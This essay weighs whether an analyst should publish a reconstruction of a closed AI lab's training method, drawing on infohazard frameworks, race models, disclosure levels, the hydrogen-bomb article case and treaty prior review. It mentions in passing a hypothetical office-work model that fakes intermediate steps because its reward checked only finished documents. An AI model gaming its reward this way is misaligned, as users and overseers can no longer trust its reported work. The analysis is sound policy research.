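Under the framework, the harm from a publication depends on whether those who would misuse the knowledge would have obtained it anyway, and whether they can understand and apply it. The benefit to defenders depends on the same two factors, and also on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. A publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves.

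The framework deals mainly with deliberate attacks, but Shevlane and Dafoe suggest extending it to people who use a technology carelessly. The extended version fits reconstructions better, since the worry is that a developer will copy a powerful training method and neglect safety. The Goldilocks zone then contains well-funded labs somewhat behind the frontier. A good insight helps labs that could almost have reached it themselves, while code matters more to less skilled teams, because the strongest can write their own.

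The analyst's claim that a program checked only the finished documents, in her draft about a model trained on office work, helps both sides. A follower learns that a simple reward was enough, and a tester learns to look for faked intermediate steps. The order of the tasks could save a follower many trial runs but is of almost no use to a tester. Shevlane and Dafoe give a similar example from nuclear engineering, where a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

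Some of the problems she describes can be fixed. The lab runs the model on its own servers, so if it finds a way to stop the model faking its work, it can apply the correction for every user at once. But competitors will still know the method. If one of them uses it to train an open-weight model with the same fault, people will keep copies that nobody can recall.

Shevlane and Dafoe would also change how writers estimate novelty. They accept that a publication does less harm if its readers would have discovered the idea themselves. But they think a writer should ignore the chance that someone else will publish it, and should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose the expert put the chance of novelty at 0.5 partly because other analysts were about to publish, and would otherwise have put it at 0.8. Under this rule she should use 0.8, which raises her estimate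 from 11 days to about 17.5. Without the rule, five writers could publish the same idea and each truthfully claim to have made little difference.

The framework covers only security, not benefits such as economic growth and public oversight of the labs. The paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. That conclusion is based on comparisons between fields, not on measurements of what publications had done, and it predates a handful of companies closing off the most advanced methods.

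### When public knowledge makes a race more dangerous

The harm from a smaller gap depends on how rivals respond to it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with a fixed research capability, $x$, and chooses a level of safety, $s$, between 0 and 1. Safety costs performance, and the better performer is more likely to win:

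$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i} + e^{mk_j}}, \qquad k_i = x_i - s_i$$

The winner's level of safety is its chance of avoiding a disaster that would hurt both states equally. The parameter $m$, called decisiveness, determines how much a small lead raises a state's chance of winning. If two equally capable states start at full safety and one cuts its level to 0.8, that state's chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% when $m$ is 1, to 77% when $m$ is 6, and to 98% when $m$ is 20.

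The researchers compared a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. In simulations with intense rivalry, the first effect was stronger when $m$ was below 6, so public knowledge made the race safer, but above 6 it made the race more dangerous. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety gives too small an advantage to justify the risk of a disaster.

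One historical example is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, the US Air Force thought the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviets' four. But by 1965 it had more than 1,000, so most of the build-up came after it learned this. The example is stronger evidence that secrecy can start a race than that openness would have stopped this one.

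The model deals with knowledge of how capable a rival is, so it applies more directly to publishing test results than to publishing a training method. Readers of a reconstruction may learn a little about how far ahead the leader is, but the main concern is that they will become more capable, which the model leaves out because it treats capabilities as fixed.

The equations still give some idea of what a narrower gap could do. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins and capabilities are public, the leader chooses

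$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{\eta}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap in capability and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, measures how much a state loses if its rival wins safely. With $\eta = 0.9$, halving the gap from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the leader's safety from 0.67 to 0.33, which doubles the chance of a disaster from 33% to 67%. This compares two races with different gaps, since the researchers did not model a publication that narrows one.

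Knowledge of methods might also make a race more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that risk generally increases with decisiveness, $m$. They expect $m$ to be low when researchers are searching a wide space of ideas and high when they are improving a known technology. A convincing reconstruction moves its readers from searching towards improving, so each extra dollar they spend is more likely to pay off. Nobody has measured $m$ for AI development, so we don't know whether it is now above the threshold.

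Other models are more directly relevant to helping a laggard. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, when rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, so help that lets it catch up is dangerous. *The IAEA Solution* examines a bargain in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. A public reconstruction gives such discoveries away, so the leader can no longer offer them in exchange for restraint.

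The decision in a single case should not rest on any one of these models. In a summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers against relying too heavily on any specific model, including their own.

### Between full publication and silence

A writer can share part of a reconstruction, share it later, or share it with fewer people. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) arranges such choices in a four-level "disclosure ladder", from full publication (L0) to delayed release (L3). The ladder is meant for researchers who make claims about AI safety and hold the code and data behind them. An outside analyst of a closed model has only clues and conclusions, so the ladder needs some adapting.

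The table applies it to the expert's code, again with invented numbers. A less detailed version has a 30% chance of being used and would save a follower two months. If publication is delayed by four months, a follower that would have found the method by itself in six months saves only two. Private sharing has a 5% chance of a leak that does as much harm as full publication.

| Choice | Level | Follower's expected gain | What the writer gives up |
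|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | L0 | 11 days | The option of withholding it later |
| Less detail | L1 | 2 days | Readers' ability to check the claim |
| Sharing with evaluators or an institute | L2 | 13 hours | Public criticism and wider safety research |
| Four-month delay | L3 | 4 days | Early warning |
| Private notice to the lab | None | 13 hours | Outside pressure to act |
| Silence | None | None | Any help to safety work, and any correction |

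Leaving out detail works best when testers and followers need different parts. The analyst could leave out the order of the tasks, which is of almost no value to testers. Navaie compares this to drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on harmful effects but not how they make the drug. In a reconstruction, it is harder to separate the evidence from the secret. If the analyst published her conclusion without the clues behind it, followers who trusted her would still have the hint, but testers could not tell whether it was sound. Removing code also does little to stop a strong follower, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn that publishing a paper without code often leads others to write the code themselves.

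A delay is useful if something will happen in the meantime, such as the lab correcting a fault or the method becoming public anyway. It makes less sense for a warning about a model already in use. At L3, the researcher immediately announces that the work exists and explains why it is restricted. For a reconstruction this could backfire, because announcing that someone has succeeded would encourage others to try, and anyone can see the same public clues. An analyst may do better to set a private date for revisiting the decision.

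Private notice helps most when the recipient can fix the problem, as OpenAI and Google could when Carlini and colleagues warned them. A lab already knows how it trained its model, so it learns something useful from a reconstruction only if the analyst has noticed a consequence it overlooked. The lab could also correct her mistakes, but it may not want to, because each denial rules out a possibility. If the lab asks for silence and she agrees, nobody outside it will know whether it fixed the problem.

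Evaluators and government institutes are more independent, and some have access to models that the analyst can't test. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes should share with their counterparts abroad. It puts algorithmic secrets and detailed knowledge of how companies develop models in the most sensitive category. The institutes would not share this information with all their counterparts by default, though they might share it with a trusted ally. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and companies that lose trust in an institute may stop giving it information unless the law compels them.

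The second concern is weaker for a reconstruction, because the company never shared it with anyone in confidence. It could still leak, and a leak from an institute could be worse than the analyst's own post if readers took the institute's interest as a sign that she was right. Evaluators outside government may also lack a safe place to work. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists secure facilities for outside audits among the things researchers still need to develop. These facilities would allow thorough testing while protecting companies' intellectual property.

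An institute's main advantage is that it can use the analyst's evidence about training methods to test the model's behaviour. If she sends it her evidence, it can check whether the model fakes intermediate steps and publish the result without saying how the lab trained the model. This warns the public while telling followers little about the method. However, she depends on the institute having the time and the will to run the test, and other researchers can't correct her reasoning in the meantime.

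Navaie proposes that a committee fill in a five-part form for each restriction. The form covers who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm is, what could reduce it, which level of the ladder applies, and when to reconsider. In a trial of the wider code of practice that includes the ladder, raters who scored eight alignment papers agreed closely. Their agreement suggests people can apply the code consistently, but it doesn't show whether the ladder keeps dangerous information from spreading.

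A writer can also combine several of these choices. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest putting extra effort into defensive tools and publishing them first. The analyst could release a test for faked intermediate steps in office work, send her evidence about the rewards to an institute, and withhold the order of the tasks until a date she has set to reconsider. Competitors might still guess from the test what she suspects about the lab's rewards. Other testers could run the test immediately, but they would have to trust her reasons for suspecting this model without seeing her evidence.

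## Nuclear secrecy, prior review and who should decide

An analyst who carefully considers whether to publish a draft can still make the wrong decision, and she is rarely the only person who could publish. If ten people draw the same conclusion from the same public clues and one posts it, the other nine achieve little by holding back.

### When the most optimistic person decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe this problem with a simple model. Several people can each take an action that affects everyone. They all want the common good, but each makes an independent error in estimating how much good the action would do. Since one person is enough to carry it out, the decision falls to whoever has the highest estimate. If the action is in fact harmful, and each of $N$ people has a probability $p$ of wrongly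 judging it safe, the chance that somebody goes ahead is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$.

Real analysts differ from those in the model in ways that could lower or raise the risk. They read each other's work, so their errors overlap. Ten of them may be equivalent to only five independent judges, which would lower the figure to 41%. But they also gain readers by publishing, which may incline them to think a text is safe. If that raised each person's chance of error to 20%, at least one of ten independent people would publish a harmful text 89% of the time.

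Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, though sharing a hazardous text is itself a risk. They can also correct their own estimates. Someone who finds that she alone wants to publish should ask why everyone else's estimate was lower. Or they can keep their opinions but leave the decision to an institution, a majority vote, or an imagined vote if they can't hold a real one. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA (DNA that combines genes from different organisms) until a conference the next year could agree on safety guidelines.

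The opposite error can occur when any one person is able to block something useful. Conjecture's policy carried this risk because it required every member of a project to agree before its results could move towards publication. The table compares three rules for ten people who each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a text in either direction.

| Rule | Chance of publishing a harmful text | Chance of blocking a useful text |
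|---|---|---|
| Anyone can publish | 65% | Almost zero |
| Anyone can block | Almost zero | 65% |
| Publish if at least six agree | 0.01% | 0.2% |

Voting looks excellent here because the errors are independent. But if a shared false belief has a 5% chance of misleading all ten, the vote will be wrong at least 5% of the time.

Some critics think the curse does little harm in practice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly favour conformity. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions in Vietnam. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures, and that scholars in the past may have been too deferential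 for other reasons. Ellsberg himself told the journalist Howard Morland that nuclear weapon designs should stay secret.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Morland had written the closest historical equivalent of a technical reconstruction. In 1978 The Progressive, a left-wing American magazine, commissioned him to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. He had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had no access to classified documents. He worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb in six months by reading, touring weapons plants and interviewing staff, mostly with official permission. Some of the people he met may have let secrets slip, so his article, like the accounts of GPT-4, may have mixed inference with leaks.

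The editors sent a draft to the Department of Energy, which tried to talk them out of publishing and then went to court. American courts presume that a prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance, is unconstitutional. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), a federal judge nevertheless granted a preliminary injunction against publishing the technical parts of the article.

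The magazine argued that the information was already public and that other countries had it or could get it. Judge Warren could not find some of the article's concepts in public sources. Even where the facts were public, he said, Morland had needed skill to recognise the relevant ones and make the right guesses. Warren did not consider the article a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of capable scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". His example was an oversight about chain reactions that French physicists made in the late 1930s and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

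Much of this applies equally to reconstructions of AI training methods. Warren also saw no reason the public needed technical details to debate nuclear secrecy, and people can debate many AI safety questions without them too.

His weighing of the harms is less convincing as a general rule. He reasoned that a court could later correct a wrongful restraint, whereas a wrongful publication might lead to nuclear annihilation, which nobody could correct. He compared how bad the two mistakes would be, but not how likely they were. A court that reasoned this way about AI could suppress almost anything someone had linked to human extinction, including the weak guess about a model that would save a follower about an hour.

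The government dropped the case within six months. During that time, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with design details on a library shelf at Los Alamos. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake. Then a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby and had worked out his own design. The Progressive published its article in November 1979. No higher court ruled on whether the injunction was lawful, but Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for decisions about classified information.

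The lawsuit also helped confirm and improve the reconstruction. Scientists at Argonne, a government laboratory, complained that officials had tacitly acknowledged in court papers that Morland's design was substantially correct, which nobody could have deduced from unclassified sources. A month after the article appeared, Morland published corrections using material that had come to light during the case. An AI lab that sued an analyst could likewise give a follower who doubted her account new reason to believe it.

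It is unclear whether Morland's article helped any country develop a hydrogen bomb. People dispute whether any country has developed one since 1979, and a country that did might not have needed the article.

### A test of independent discovery

Fifteen years before the case, the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California tested how much people could work out from public sources. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, the Nth Country Experiment began in the spring of 1964. The lab asked young physicists with recent doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified literature. Three took part, but only two were involved for most of the time. Their overseers communicated with them only in writing, to avoid giving anything away through facial expressions.

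The lab expected the work to take a year, but it took about three. The physicists produced a credible design for an atomic bomb, and a weapons designer later told them it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. The physicists said they succeeded partly because they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not known, and partly because of everything researchers had published since 1945.

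The experiment supports the argument that capable people will find an idea independently once they know that it works. But the lab had chosen its physicists carefully, and James Frank, who edited the records, doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. The physicists also had unclassified help from the lab's computers. The hydrogen bomb seems to have been harder. The team saw no way to design a credible one without a test explosion, and George Rathjens, a professor at MIT, had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable design, but none had succeeded. Morland then managed it, at least in outline, so the time a discovery takes may depend heavily on who is trying to make it.

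The lab also had no comparison group, so the experiment can't show how much time an outline like Morland's would have saved. Writers now have to guess how much a reconstruction would speed up an AI team, but an AI lab could measure it. The lab could ask two similar teams to match a result it had already achieved, give only one of them an outside reconstruction, and compare how long they took.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

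A country that knows how to design a bomb still needs fissile material, which the National Security Archive calls the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the Livermore records, the plants to produce it would have cost about $60 million at the time and needed several hundred staff. Governments could guard the material even after the design got out. AI developers need chips, but companies sell those for many ordinary purposes, and the well-funded followers who would gain most from a reconstruction already have them.

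Compute still gives some protection, because testing algorithmic innovations at full scale takes far more of it than developing many of them does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce limits on AI research, cites an estimate that developers worked out around half of the algorithmic innovations in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. More people can afford that much compute than can afford a plutonium plant.

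The secrets also have different owners. In 1979, the American government knew how the hydrogen bomb worked and could tell that Morland was broadly right. Several AI companies each hold their own training methods, so a government that wanted to judge a reconstruction might have to ask a company with a commercial interest in the answer. That company would have a weak legal case against an analyst who worked from public evidence, because American trade-secret law generally protects against theft and breaches of confidence but allows reverse-engineering.

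AI methods also go out of date faster than hydrogen bomb designs. When Warren ruled, the United States had possessed the hydrogen bomb for about 26 years, and only five countries had one. The best open-weight AI models trail closed ones by about four months on average, and the injunction lasted six. A six-month injunction on an AI method could preserve most of a leader's advantage, or it could protect a method that everyone had discovered in the meantime. It could also keep a safety warning from the public for as long as the model was in use.

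### Prior review under an international agreement

In 2025 Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and several colleagues drafted an international treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence prematurely. Governments would restrict AI research as well as chips, because better algorithms could otherwise make up for a shortage of chips. They would ban some research, chiefly work likely to advance the most capable models, and monitor similar work.

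Scher lists 28 ways to verify compliance, including whistleblowers, inspections and automated review of computer code. Two are forms of prior review. Organisations and individuals likely to do banned research would have to register any planned research in the monitored category, and submit the results before publishing them. Reviewers would check that none of it was banned, perhaps using automated classifiers to save time. OpenAI and Anthropic would certainly have to take part. Scher deliberately leaves open exactly what research to ban and who should run the checks, but suggests a technical body staffed by representatives of some of the signatory countries.

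It is unclear whether an independent analyst would have to submit a reconstruction. She runs no experiments, but she might have enough expertise to count as high-risk. Her work could also undermine another measure on the list, securing existing algorithms so that groups outside the leading labs learn only what they can from the open-source community.

Scher acknowledges that it is hard to predict what research will lead to, and that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect. The greatest difficulty is that a country could run experiments in a secret data centre. This would become harder to detect once AI systems could do the research themselves, because the project would need few or no human experts who might talk. By a rough estimate, tens of thousands of people now have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to track. Scher guesses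 that criminalising the research would reduce research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

Prior review would do more to prevent accidental disclosure than deliberate evasion. Reviewers could warn a compliant lab before publication that its paper revealed a banned method, but a secret project would submit nothing. Reviewers would also need to know the banned methods to recognise them. They would therefore accumulate secrets from many labs, and a leak from their office could do far more damage than a single reconstruction.

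### Legal limits and political objections

Under existing law, the US government would have a weaker case for blocking publication of a reconstruction than it had against The Progressive. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers because the government had not shown that publication would cause grave and irreparable harm. Warren thought the Progressive case differed mainly because a specific law, the Atomic Energy Act, prohibited the disclosure. Under that law, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even someone with no connection to the government. The United States has no equivalent law for AI training methods.

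Without a law like the Atomic Energy Act, the government could block a blog post only by persuading a court that it threatened direct and immediate harm. Any harm would come indirectly, through another developer, and possibly years later. Congress could pass such a law, but it would restrict a much wider range of ordinary research, and the courts might strike it down. Scher also cites the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government block publication of patent applications that affect national security, but an analyst describing somebody else's model has nothing to patent.

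Export controls leave a similar gap. The US Export Administration Regulations generally exempt published unclassified technology and software, meaning material available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting on an open website counts as publication, with exceptions for certain encryption software and files for making firearms. An analyst who posts her reconstruction publicly is therefore normally outside the rules, but sending unpublished technical details to a colleague abroad may count as an export. In this respect the law restricts private sharing more than full publication, even though private sharing is often safer.

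Prior review also gives power to whoever controls it. The Progressive's editors believed that secrecy let a small security elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and some official actions supported their view. When a member of Congress submitted Morland's questions about plutonium production, the Department of Energy classified the questions. During the lawsuit, Warren heard the most sensitive evidence in private, and the magazine's lawyers could not tell their own clients what it contained. An AI review body could suppress the news that a model's chain of thought had been exposed to its lab's reward code, on the grounds that the details revealed the lab's training tasks. Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, governments could misuse some of the proposed measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Letting the labs review outside work would be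 worse, because they would be judging criticism of their own products.

A national rule also doesn't apply abroad. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to national laws, the unilateralist's curse reappears between countries, because the most permissive country decides for the rest. An anonymous writer could publish from that country, and a capable AI agent could assemble the same public clues without anyone publishing a reconstruction. Compulsory review is therefore more practical for large labs, which have staff, offices and chips that inspectors can find, than for independent analysts.

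A voluntary panel is more realistic for an analyst. She could send her draft to five people who understand both training methods and safety, including some with no stake in the lab or her readership, and agree in advance to follow the majority. If each reviewer has an independent 10% chance of error, the majority will wrongly approve a harmful draft about 0.9% of the time, compared with 10% if she decides alone with the same accuracy. Giving each reviewer a veto would reduce that risk further but block 41% of useful drafts. She should also give the reviewers a deadline, so that a warning about a model doesn't appear after the lab has replaced it.
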